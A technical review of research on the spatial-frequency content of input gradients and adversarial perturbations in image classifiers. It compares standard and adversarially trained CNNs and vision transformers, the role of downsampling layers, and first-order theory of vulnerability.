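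Pairs with the same architecture give a clearer comparison. The value is lower with adversarial training, at 0.31 or 0.35 instead of 0.55 for ResNet-50 and 0.17 instead of 0.37 for ViT-B. These differences of 0.20 to 0.24 are much larger than the 0.02 gap between the groups, which compares a standard transformer with a robust convolutional network. But the standard networks also differ from each other by up to 0.20, so architecture matters about as much as adversarial training on this measure. The networks in each pair can also differ in other aspects of training. For instance, Mo's network used a training recipe designed for transformers and a perturbation budget of 8/255, while Engstrom's used 4/255.

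The ratios are shares of log-magnitude, so a ratio 1.7 times lower doesn't mean 1.7 times less high-frequency energy. They also come from batch-averaged gradients, so they mainly describe what the gradients in each batch have in common.

Gradient size may also account for part of the gap. How much it could explain depends on where the radial profile stops. If the profile leaves out the corners of the spectrum, so that white noise scores 0.5, then ResNet-50, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B score higher than noise, which size alone can't explain. If it includes the corners, every network in the table scores below white noise, and the table doesn't rule out a large contribution from gradient size.

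The last column shows why frequency content and stability need to be measured separately. ConvNeXt-B has the highest high-frequency ratio of all twelve networks, and Swin-B's is almost the same, but among the eight standard networks ConvNeXt-B has the second most stable gradient and Swin-B has by far the least stable. The correlation between the two scores across those eight networks is about −0.46, or about −0.29 without Swin-B. Jiang and Chen write that attention-based networks have smoother gradients than convolutional ones, and cite ViT-B/16. However, Swin-B also uses attention, and its high-frequency ratio equals that of ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

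### Fourier-sensitivity across datasets and training methods

Krishnamachari and colleagues used Fourier-sensitivity curves, which avoid both batch averaging and dependence on gradient size. They found that each network's frequency preference was consistent across 1,000 randomly chosen validation images per dataset.

Among standard networks, the curve depends heavily on the training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on CIFAR-100 are similar. ImageNet networks respond to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Networks trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, are already most sensitive to low frequencies. Resolution can't explain the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10, because both use 32 × 32 pixel images.

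Adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies on all three main datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), and on ImageNet this holds across several architectures. This is the most consistent result in the comparison. The size of the change therefore depends on how sensitive the standard network already is to low frequencies. A standard SVHN network is already much closer to this pattern than a standard CIFAR-10 network, so adversarial training can shift it much less.

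Training on images with added Gaussian noise also lowers the curve, but only slightly. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, which gives a typical L2 length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The adversarial perturbations were limited to an L2 length of 1. The noise changed the spectrum less, despite being more than five times as long, because most of it points in directions that barely affect the loss.

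Ordinary training on altered images can also lower the frequencies to which a network responds. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images and found that severe noise, strong blurring, JPEG compression and pixelation shifted the networks' sensitivity towards low frequencies. Severe noise masks fine detail, and the other corruptions remove or distort it, so it becomes less useful for classification. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the original textures no longer identify the object, had a similar effect. A low-frequency gradient therefore does not show that a network was adversarially trained.

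Architecture also affects these curves. Among standard ImageNet networks, Inception-v3 is more sensitive to low frequencies, which agrees with its low ratio in Jiang and Chen's table. ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks, BiT and MixNet, are sensitive across the spectrum, though their sensitivity tapers off at the highest frequencies. Popular convolutional networks generally have similar curves.

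The two studies disagree about the vision transformer. Krishnamachari and colleagues find it sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Jiang and Chen give ViT-B/16 the lowest ratio of any standard network. Their different methods might explain this. Krishnamachari and colleagues sum the energy in each ring, which favours the outer rings because they contain more frequency components, and they keep image-specific detail. Jiang and Chen do neither. But those choices also affect the results for convolutional networks, so they can explain the transformer's change of rank only if the transformer differs from those networks in some relevant way, for example if more of its fine detail varies from image to image. The two groups may also have used differently trained copies of the network. Running both measures on one copy would help separate these explanations.

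### Does adversarial training move a network from high to low frequencies?

Such results are often read as showing that standard networks rely on high frequencies and that adversarial training makes them rely on low ones instead. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) argue for a version of this view in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*. They trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial perturbations against the robust network had most of their amplitude at low frequencies. Its first-layer filters were smoother than the standard network's, and its first-layer activations had a larger low-frequency share. Keeping only the central 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 Fourier coefficients of each clean image lowered the robust network's accuracy just from 76.7% to 74.2%.

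None of these measurements is an input gradient, and some are hard to interpret as spatial frequency. For the activations, Huang and colleagues count only the constant component as low-frequency, so a slow ramp counts as high-frequency. During training, the ratio of this constant component to everything else rose from about 1 to 6.36 in the robust network and to 2.03 in the standard one. This shows that the robust network's first layer produces a stronger average signal, but not how the rest divides between coarse and fine patterns. To map the filters' frequencies, they unrolled each filter's channels, rows and columns into a single line before the transform, so a "high frequency" can be a change between colour channels instead of between neighbouring pixels.

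Maiya and colleagues reject the general claim. In their view, researchers assumed that invisible perturbations must be high-frequency, and the early success of defences based on blurring and JPEG compression seemed to confirm it. Most of that evidence came from CIFAR-10, and the same defences looked much less convincing on larger datasets. Maiya and colleagues also argue that nobody can run the opposite test fairly, because removing low frequencies from an image destroys much of the information that identifies the object, so a fall in accuracy would be weak evidence about the attack.

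Maiya and colleagues averaged the cosine transforms of gradients under PGD attack for standard and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's gradient is strongest towards high frequencies and the adversarially trained network's towards low ones. On the other two datasets, the standard network's gradient is already in the low-to-middle range, and adversarial training concentrates it further. They report the same pattern for other architectures, other image sizes and L2 attacks. They conclude that frequency content depends on the dataset, and that the claim of a shift from high to low frequencies is "not entirely true".

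The two studies agree more than this wording suggests. Maiya and colleagues' maps and Krishnamachari and colleagues' curves both show a change from high frequencies in standard networks to low frequencies in robust ones on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, both show that robust networks have lower-frequency gradients than standard ones. The studies differ in how they describe the standard ImageNet network, with one reporting a broad curve that peaks in the mid-range and the other reporting low-to-middle activity.

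That difference could arise from a single spectrum, because the studies group coefficients differently. Suppose the power of each coefficient falls with its distance k from the centre as exp(−k/50). On a map of individual coefficients, the lowest frequencies are the strongest, and the power at k = 100 is only about 14% of the power near the centre. But the number of coefficients in a ring grows with k, so the ring sums follow k·exp(−k/50), which peaks at k = 50. For a 224 × 224 image, that is in the middle third of the frequency range.

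On CIFAR-10, the same counting effect exaggerates the high-frequency result. The ring sums of white noise rise until ring 16, so a gradient no rougher than white noise could produce the high-frequency peak that Krishnamachari and colleagues found. Maiya and colleagues' map doesn't have this bias, and it also shows that the standard network's gradient is weighted towards high frequencies. Their evidence is independent but imprecise, because they give no numbers for the histogram-equalised maps and may have averaged signed coefficients.

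Image resolution may explain some of the apparent dataset dependence, because the same number of cycles per image counts as a much higher frequency on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Resolution can't explain all of it, because standard SVHN networks have low-frequency gradients even though SVHN images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images.

Accuracy on blurred images is a check that doesn't depend on gradients. Krishnamachari and colleagues removed every frequency above a cutoff from the test images and compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. For ImageNet, they used a subset of 25 classes. The cutoffs below are in cycles per image.

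| Dataset and training | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, milder filter | Accuracy, stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.9% | 24.9% (cutoff 7) | 18.6% (cutoff 5) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 81.6% | 76.1% (cutoff 7) | 67.5% (cutoff 5) |
| ImageNet subset, standard | 84.6% | 77.2% (cutoff 37) | 54.2% (cutoff 20) |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial | 81.8% | 75.8% (cutoff 37) | 54.3% (cutoff 20) |

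A cutoff of 5 on CIFAR-10 and one of 37 on ImageNet both keep roughly the lowest third of the frequency range along each axis. At these cutoffs, the standard CIFAR-10 network loses 76 percentage points of accuracy and the standard ImageNet network loses 7. Adversarial training greatly reduces the drop on CIFAR-10 but makes almost no difference on the ImageNet subset, even with the stronger filter. This is good evidence for Maiya and colleagues' view that CIFAR-10 results don't generalise. The results also suggest that "reliance" can refer to two different things. A gradient shows which small changes affect the loss, while filtering shows which information the network needs to classify the image. Adversarial training can shift the gradient toward lower frequencies without much changing the information the network needs.

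Maiya and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed frequencies during training and tested the resulting networks on normal images. When they dropped 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies, the CIFAR-10 network lost about 2% of its accuracy, the TinyImageNet network about 10% and the ImageNet network about 35%. Dropping nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. Evidently, a CIFAR-10 classifier can learn its task from fine detail much more easily than an ImageNet classifier can.

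The results therefore support the shift claim only as a comparison. On the datasets studied, a network's gradient has lower-frequency content after adversarial training than after standard training on the same data. Describing this difference as a move "from high to low" fits CIFAR-10 much better than ImageNet, and hardly fits SVHN.

### Comparisons of perturbations from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons cover newer kinds of network, but most analyse finished adversarial perturbations instead of gradients. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They then low-pass filtered the adversarial images at increasing cutoffs and compared the networks' accuracy on them with their accuracy on clean images filtered the same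 way.

Chen and colleagues found that standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified low-pass versions of adversarial and clean images with almost the same accuracy. When they let in more high frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% because image content returned, then fell to zero because the perturbation returned too. For transformers, there was already a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies. For two adversarially trained convolutional networks, the low and middle frequencies of the perturbation also reduced accuracy. Swapping frequency bands between clean and adversarial images confirmed this difference between a standard and a robust ResNet-18.

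These results fit the gradient measurements for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but the evidence for transformers is less consistent. A weakness at low to middle frequencies agrees with ViT-B/16's low ratio in Jiang and Chen's table, but not with the middle and high frequencies that Krishnamachari and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also group Swin-B with the other transformers, although its ratio in Jiang and Chen's table is among the highest. Jiang and Chen measured gradients on ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues used sign-based perturbations on smaller images, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

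Chen and colleagues also plotted the average log-amplitude of 1,000 adversarial images minus that of the originals. The difference was largest at high frequencies, though this pattern was weaker for the robust network than for the standard one. White noise would also produce a high-frequency excess in such a plot, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies that a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies increases those amplitudes by the largest factor. The plot is therefore informative only as a comparison between the two networks.

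The 2026 study by Huang and colleagues adds a classifier built on a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They froze the generator and trained only a linear layer to predict the class from its internal activations. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against this classifier had less high-frequency content than those against a standard network and resembled those against an adversarially trained one. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than the standard network, but was not competitive with adversarial training against larger ones. Perturbations against networks with quite different robustness can therefore have similar spectra.

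Their ImageNet results support the argument that frequency content depends on the dataset. Perturbations against a standard ViT-B/16 had less high-frequency content than those against the standard CIFAR-10 network. They had more mid-frequency content than perturbations against either the robust transformer or the diffusion-based classifier. The diffusion-based classifier first compresses the image with a separate encoder, which also shapes the perturbation, so the perturbation's spectrum doesn't reflect the diffusion features alone.

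Huang and colleagues directly compare the input gradients of robust networks only. They added a training term that pulls a classifier's internal features towards those of another network, either a diffusion model or a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images. Using the diffusion model shrank the classifier's gradient, mostly at low frequencies, and improved robustness. Using the noisy-image network instead increased the classifier's sensitivity to middle and high frequencies and reduced robustness. Since the diffusion model helped mainly by reducing low-frequency sensitivity, an already robust network can become more robust without its gradient moving further towards low frequencies.

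## How network architecture puts high frequencies into the gradient

Ablation experiments, which change one part of a network and leave the rest alone, suggest that two features of convolutional networks add high frequencies to the gradient. These are the layers that reduce resolution and the use of small filters that are the same at every position. Comparing the spectra of different trained networks can't show which component is responsible, because the networks usually differ in several ways at once.

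### How pooling and strided convolution pass gradients back

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of smaller and smaller grids. Backpropagation runs the other way, so at each downsampling layer it turns a small grid of gradients into a larger one. The type of layer determines which values fill the extra positions.

Max-pooling typically replaces each 2 × 2 window with its largest entry. A small change to any other entry doesn't affect the output, so the largest entry receives the whole gradient and the other three receive zero. Average-pooling outputs the mean of the window, so each entry receives a quarter of the gradient. For a window (0.2, 0.9; 0.4, 0.1) and an incoming gradient of 1, max-pooling passes back (0, 1; 0, 0) and average-pooling passes back (0.25, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25).

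Suppose the incoming gradient is perfectly smooth, with a value of 1 at every window. Average-pooling produces a uniform map. Max-pooling produces a map with the same mean but four times the energy, and 75% of that energy lies above frequency zero. If the largest entry is in the same corner of every window, all of that 75% is in the finest patterns the grid can hold. If its position varies at random, the energy spreads over many frequencies, with the most power at the finest ones. Average-pooling also adds high frequencies when the incoming gradient differs between windows, because it produces blocks with abrupt edges.

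Max-pooling can also make the gradient unstable. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified*, a 2021 tutorial, includes a window with the values 0.48, 0.50 and 0.00, where the second entry receives the whole gradient. Raising the first entry by 0.03 moves the gradient to that entry, although the output rises by only 0.01.

A strided convolution moves a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image more than one pixel at a time and computes a weighted sum of the pixels it covers at each position. At stride 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, describe the backward pass as a transposed convolution. It places a copy of the kernel at every output position, scaled by the gradient there, and adds up the copies. With a 2 × 2 kernel at stride 2, the copies don't overlap, so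 each pixel's gradient depends on only one of the four weights.

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16 × 16 image and the 2 × 2 kernel (1, 1; 1, −1). The gradient of the summed output is this kernel repeated across the image. It is a weighted sum of four sign patterns, where each pattern's weight is the average of the kernel's entries multiplied by the pattern's signs.

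| Pattern | Signs in the cell | Amount | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +, +; +, + | (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | 25% |
| Finest vertical stripes | +, −; +, − | (1 − 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 | 25% |
| Finest horizontal stripes | +, +; −, − | (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 | 25% |
| Checkerboard | +, −; −, + | (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5 | 25% |

The last three patterns alternate from pixel to pixel in at least one direction, so 75% of the energy is at the pixel-alternation limit. White noise in an image of the same size would have about 1% of its energy there, because these patterns are only three of the 256 coefficients. Because the layer is linear, this rough pattern does not change with the input.

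This kernel causes a corresponding problem in the forward pass, called aliasing. It outputs −2 everywhere for a checkerboard of +1 and −1, and also for a uniform image of −1, so later layers receive the same input from both. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier did not learn filters to prevent aliasing, although in principle it could have. According to *Frequency Pooling* (2021), average-pooling limits aliasing better than max-pooling or strided convolution, but the other two became popular because they seemed to give better accuracy.

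According to Kinoshita and Kiya, a stride-2 kernel avoids these artifacts exactly when it is the convolution of a 2 × 2 block of equal weights with some other filter. For a single row of three weights, the middle weight must equal the sum of the outer two, as in (1, 2, 1). Even the uniform row (1, 1, 1) fails, because pixels alternate between receiving two weights and receiving one. Average-pooling always meets the condition, but ordinary training does not force a learned kernel to meet it.

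Kinoshita and Kiya also inserted a fixed averaging layer before each strided convolution. This removed the checkerboard from the backward pass and raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy in all four networks they tried. ResNet-18, for example, improved from 81.2% to 86.2%.

The most extreme case is a 1 × 1 kernel at stride 2, which uses one pixel in four and passes no gradient to the others. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that their ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain such layers. They used gradient descent to reconstruct an image from the internal activations of an untrained ResNet-34, and the reconstruction was noisier than one from a version of the network that downsampled by smooth interpolation.

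### Changing the downsampling layers

Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and computed the power/frequency slope at each layer. The slope stayed roughly stable between downsampling steps but jumped towards zero at each one, meaning relatively more high-frequency content. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend. When they replaced the downsampling operations with average-pooling, the high-frequency content fell and the checkerboard pattern in the displayed gradients became fainter.

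The jumps are hard to interpret because the gradient map changes size at each one, and Muzellec and colleagues warn that this makes the slopes on either side of a jump not comparable. Comparing networks at the same layer is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling. According to their appendix, the modified ResNet50 also had average-pooling in place of its strided convolutions.

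Their experiments on VGG16, an older network that downsamples only by max-pooling, separate the two more clearly. High-frequency content again rose at every max-pooling layer, while average-pooling reduced it below the level after an ordinary convolution. Setting the max-pooling stride to 1, so that the layer no longer reduced resolution, also weakened the artifact, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. In VGG16, then, the artifact depends on both taking the maximum and skipping positions.

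Some high-frequency content remained in the gradient of the ResNet50 with average-pooling. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that striding caused it. This is plausible even without strided convolutions, because average-pooling with a stride still produces blocks with sharp edges in the gradient.

### Is the high-frequency part of the gradient noise?

Muzellec and colleagues argue that this high-frequency content carries no useful information. To test this, they removed the gradient's high frequencies and used the rest to predict how the network's output would change when they perturbed the image. They compared f(x + ε) with the linear prediction f(x) + ε·g, where f is the network's output, ε here is the perturbation itself, and g is either the full or the filtered gradient. The filtered gradients gave errors close to the full gradient's, even when only very low frequencies remained. Gradients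 of zeros, shuffled gradients and random noise all gave larger errors.

What this proves depends on the perturbations ε. If h is the part of the gradient that the filter removes, the two predictions differ by exactly h·ε, and only the high-frequency part of ε contributes to that product. A smooth perturbation would therefore give the same prediction with or without the filter, however large h was. Muzellec and colleagues report using different values of ε, but they don't say how they drew them or what frequencies the perturbations contained.

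The results suggest that the perturbations were mostly smooth, with little high-frequency energy. For ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the error with a gradient of zeros was about ten times the error with the most heavily filtered gradient, which keeps well under 1% of the coefficients. If the perturbations had been white noise, a tenfold difference would require those few coefficients to hold about 99% of the gradient's energy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that these gradients contain a lot of high-frequency content.

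The result would be very different for an attacker's perturbation. If 60% of the gradient's energy lies above the cutoff, the filtered gradient would predict only 40% of the first-order change from a small L2 step along the full gradient. The high-frequency part belongs to the derivative and is not a measurement error, so it correctly predicts how the output changes under a small enough high-frequency perturbation.

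The test supports only the narrower conclusion that fine detail in the gradient matters little for predicting the effect of smooth changes. That may be enough for Muzellec and colleagues' purpose, which was to explain a network's decisions. They scored explanations by how much the prediction changed when they added or removed pixels in order of importance. Filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.28 for ResNet50, but only from 0.09 to 0.10 for the vision transformer.

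### Small filters and the features that training selects

Downsampling can add high frequencies to the input gradient before any training. Architecture may also add them by influencing what the network learns. Many settings of a large network's weights can fit the same training data, and the architecture influences which of them training reaches. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue that small convolutional filters favour settings that use high-frequency features.

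By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a small area can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. For example, a filter with a single nonzero pixel responds equally to every frequency, while a filter that averages the whole image responds only to frequency zero. From this principle, Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that shrinking the filters of a linear convolutional network shifts the energy of the combined filter towards high frequencies.

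The proof doesn't fully establish this. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the energy outside the low-frequency band, and raising a minimum need not raise the actual value. The step from one filter to several is also faulty, because it implies that stacking filters can't increase the low-frequency share. The small, smooth filter (1, 2, 1) is a counterexample. It has about 92% of its energy in the lower half of the frequency range, and applying it twice raises that share to about 98.5%.

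The experimental evidence is stronger. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks link every pixel to every unit, and full-width convolutional networks use filters as large as the image. Bounded-width networks use the usual small filters, and locally connected networks also use small filters but learn separate weights for each position. The bounded-width networks had the most high-frequency content in both their input gradients and the perturbations that made them misclassify images. Locally connected networks had less, particularly the deeper ones, so the effect depends on both small filters and reusing the same weights at every position.

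In another experiment, they hid a class-specific signal in one frequency band of every training and test image and checked which networks learned to use it. The table gives test accuracy for linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, these kinds of linear networks scored between 35% and 41%.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|---|
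| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width convolution | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Locally connected | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Bounded-width convolution | 100% | 94% | 98% |

All four networks could use the low-frequency signal, but only the network with small shared filters made much use of the high-frequency signal. This is good evidence that architecture affects which features a network learns. The data also matter, since the perturbation spectra of the different architectures looked the same on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency information.

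Ortega Caro and colleagues also found that perturbations against a ResNet18 moved from low to high frequencies as training progressed. This seems to conflict with Muzellec and colleagues' claim that the high frequencies are not a by-product of training, but Ortega Caro's group measured finished perturbations on CIFAR-10, while Muzellec's group measured the layer-by-layer slope of ImageNet gradients. Both causes could also operate in one network if downsampling adds fine patterns from the start and training later makes the network use more of the fine detail in the image.

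Vision transformers rely much less on convolution. On CIFAR-10, perturbations against transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against a ResNet18 of similar accuracy, and smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations. A transformer's first layer still applies the same weights to every patch, so it is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch its own weights, the perturbations shifted to even lower frequencies.

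With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps, PGD fooled every transformer on at least 99.7% of images and the ResNet18 on 100%. A network can therefore have lower-frequency perturbations and still be almost completely vulnerable at a standard budget. These success rates are too close to the maximum to rank the networks, but a smaller budget might have separated them.

### Why a robust network with the same layers can have a smoother gradient

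The architecture determines where high frequencies can enter the gradient, and the weights determine how much of them reaches the pixels. A stride-2 layer with the kernel (1, 1; 1, 1) turns a uniform gradient into another uniform one, while the kernel (1, 1; 1, −1) puts 75% of the energy at the pixel-alternation limit. Convolutions nearer the input then filter what the downsampling layers add. The row filter (1, 2, 1) cancels an alternating pattern, while (−1, 2, −1) multiplies its amplitude by four. In the trained VGG16, the convolutions between pooling layers smoothed the gradient. The untrained version's gradient had slightly more high-frequency content.

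Herdt and colleagues' 2024 study suggests that adversarial training does not remove the checkerboard artifact where it arises. They changed the backward pass of every strided convolution after the first so that it averaged four copies of the gradient, three of them shifted by one pixel. This change, which works like Kinoshita and Kiya's smoothing layer, lowered the total variation (a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels) of hidden-layer gradients by 13% for a standard ResNet50 and by 19% for a robust one. The robust network's hidden gradients therefore contain checkerboard noise too. Its larger percentage reduction may only mean that the rest of its gradient was smoother.

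These reductions are also fairly small, so on this measure the checkerboard from the later strided convolutions accounts for a limited part of the roughness in hidden layers. It may account for even less of the roughness at the input. Herdt and colleagues' ResNet34 examples, which used a related attribution method called DeepLift, showed a strong checkerboard in the hidden layers but smooth maps at the input.

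If the artifact persists in a robust network's hidden layers, the layers closer to the image probably do much of the smoothing. The robust ResNet-20 discussed earlier had smoother first-layer filters than its standard counterpart. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) cites a finding that aliasing is strongly associated with robustness, which fits an explanation based on learned filters. But none of these studies tracks a robust network's gradient layer by layer to the pixels.

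Adversarial training penalizes large gradients, and any fine pattern that a downsampling layer adds makes the gradient larger. Training therefore favors filters that cancel the pattern before it reaches the pixels. But low-frequency parts of the gradient also add to its size, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why adversarial training reduces high frequencies more.

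## What theory says about gradient frequency and vulnerability

To first order, an attacker's gain depends on the size of the gradient and not on its frequency content. Robust training can still reduce the gradient's high-frequency content as a side effect. Photographs vary much less at high frequencies, so shrinking the gradient there harms the network's fit to the data less than shrinking it at low frequencies.

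### Gradient size and first-order vulnerability

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g · δ, where g is the loss gradient. The best L2 perturbation of size ε is the gradient rescaled to length ε, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. The best L-infinity perturbation of size ε is ε times the gradient's signs, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the increase is ε times the gradient's dual norm, which is the largest value of g · δ over all perturbations of size 1.

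A unitary Fourier transform preserves the L2 norm. If two gradients have the same L2 norm, a small L2 attack therefore raises the loss equally for both, even if one has all its energy in low frequencies and the other in pixel-to-pixel alternation.

The transform does not preserve the L1 norm, which depends on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a gradient of L2 norm 1, the L1 norm is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and about 55 if all entries have equal magnitude. But the L1 norm doesn't favour low or high frequencies either. Multiplying a gradient by a checkerboard of +1 and −1 swaps its lowest and highest frequencies without changing the absolute value of any entry, so both norms stay the same.

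The same trick gives a result that holds for attacks of any size. After shifting the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5, we can reverse the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern, in every image, and give the classifier a new first layer that reverses those signs again. The classifier's answers stay the same, and every attack on the old system has an equally large counterpart on the new one, so accuracy under attack is identical at every L2 and L-infinity budget. However, the gradient's low and high frequencies have changed places, and most of the images' energy is now at high frequencies. A gradient's spectrum therefore can't determine vulnerability by itself, but its relation to the spectrum of the data might still matter.

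Standard networks have much larger input gradients than robust ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images. It was 3,013 for a standard ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, the figures were 3,892 and 37.

Removing high frequencies alone is unlikely to produce such a difference. If the L2 norms of the two ResNet-50 gradients also differ by a factor of 53, the removed frequencies would have to contain 99.96% of the standard gradient's energy. Adversarial training probably shrinks the low frequencies considerably as well.

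### Where the first-order argument stops

For larger steps, the curvature of the loss matters. If the loss has slope 1 and second derivative 100 in some direction, moving a distance ε in that direction changes the loss by about ε + 50ε². The curvature term is larger than the slope term once ε exceeds 0.02.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether such terms dominate in practice. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training and gradient penalty, at many strengths, and attacked them with PGD. The average gradient norm almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was, regardless of the training method. This is good evidence for the first-order account, but the attacks had an L-infinity budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255), which is about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

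A small loss gradient at an image doesn't guarantee that the network will resist attacks on it. A ten-step PGD attack failed on about 25 of the 10,000 images given to the standard ResNet-50, and the gradient norm on those images averaged only 0.03. The attack probably failed because the network gave the correct class a probability near 1, which made the loss gradients tiny. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, still reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

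A small gradient norm isn't strictly necessary for robustness either, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call it a necessary condition. A large gradient is dangerous only if it keeps pointing in a similar direction over the distance the attacker can move. If the loss contains the term 0.01 sin(1000 u · x), where x is the input and u is a pattern of length 1, the gradient of that term can reach a length of 10, but the term can never change the loss by more than 0.02.

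The gradient's spectrum matters when the attacker can use only certain frequencies, because the gain from an L2 attack is then proportional to the square root of those frequencies' share of the gradient's energy. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) provide a baseline for restricted attacks by letting PGD change only a random subset of pixel values in images given to an ImageNet ResNet-50. When PGD could change only 10% of the values, it needed about 10 times the L-infinity budget, or about 3.2 times the L2 budget, to succeed as often as an unrestricted attack.

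The L2 result matches the square-root rule because a random 10% of the dimensions holds, on average, 10% of the gradient's energy. A frequency band is not a random selection, so a band with 10% of the coefficients could hold most of the energy in one network's gradient and almost none in another's. Two networks with equal gradient norms could therefore differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to the same band-limited attack.

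The gradient's spectrum can also affect vulnerability, depending on the norm that limits the attack. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that may change every Fourier coefficient by up to ε. The first-order gain is ε times the sum of the magnitudes of the gradient's Fourier coefficients. For a fixed L2 norm, this sum is smallest when the energy is concentrated in a few coefficients, whether they are at low or high frequencies. The paper shows that linear convolutional networks resist these attacks because gradient descent leads them towards weights with few large Fourier coefficients.

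### Why robust training should reduce high frequencies more

A linear model shows how a penalty that treats all frequencies alike can still lower the frequency content of a gradient. Suppose a model predicts a numerical label y from the image's frequency coefficients, and suppose these coefficients have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other. The prediction is the sum of w_k X_k, where X_k is a coefficient and w_k its weight. The gradient of the prediction is just the list of weights. Without a penalty, least squares gives

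w_k = c_k / v_k,

where c_k is the covariance of X_k with the label and v_k is the variance of X_k. Now add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. Setting the derivative with respect to w_k to zero gives −2c_k + 2v_k w_k + 2λw_k = 0, so

w_k = c_k / (v_k + λ) = (c_k / v_k) · v_k / (v_k + λ).

The penalty multiplies each weight by v_k / (v_k + λ), which is close to 1 when the variance v_k is much larger than λ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) confirms that CIFAR-10 images have most of their strength at low frequencies. The variances below are invented for illustration, with λ = 10 and both unpenalised weights equal to 1.

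| | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the coefficient | 100 | 1 |
| Weight after the penalty | 100/110 = 0.91 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| Reduction in squared weight | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Increase in squared error | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Shrinking each weight reduces the model's accuracy by the same amount, but the squared weight falls almost six times as much at the high frequency. The high-frequency share of the gradient's energy falls from 50% to 1%, while the gradient's L2 norm falls by about a third, from 1.41 to 0.91. A large change in the spectrum can therefore accompany a modest reduction in first-order vulnerability.

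The formula also suggests why standard training might produce high-frequency gradients. If two coefficients have the same covariance with the label but variances of 1 and 100, the unpenalised weight on the first is 100 times the weight on the second. With λ = 10, it is still 10 times as large. The penalty always increases the relative weight of high-variance frequencies, but it doesn't necessarily make the gradient mostly low-frequency.

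As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, these covariances are half the difference between the classes' average images. Averages of many photographs are usually smooth, so a heavily penalised linear classifier would have a smooth gradient resembling a class template.

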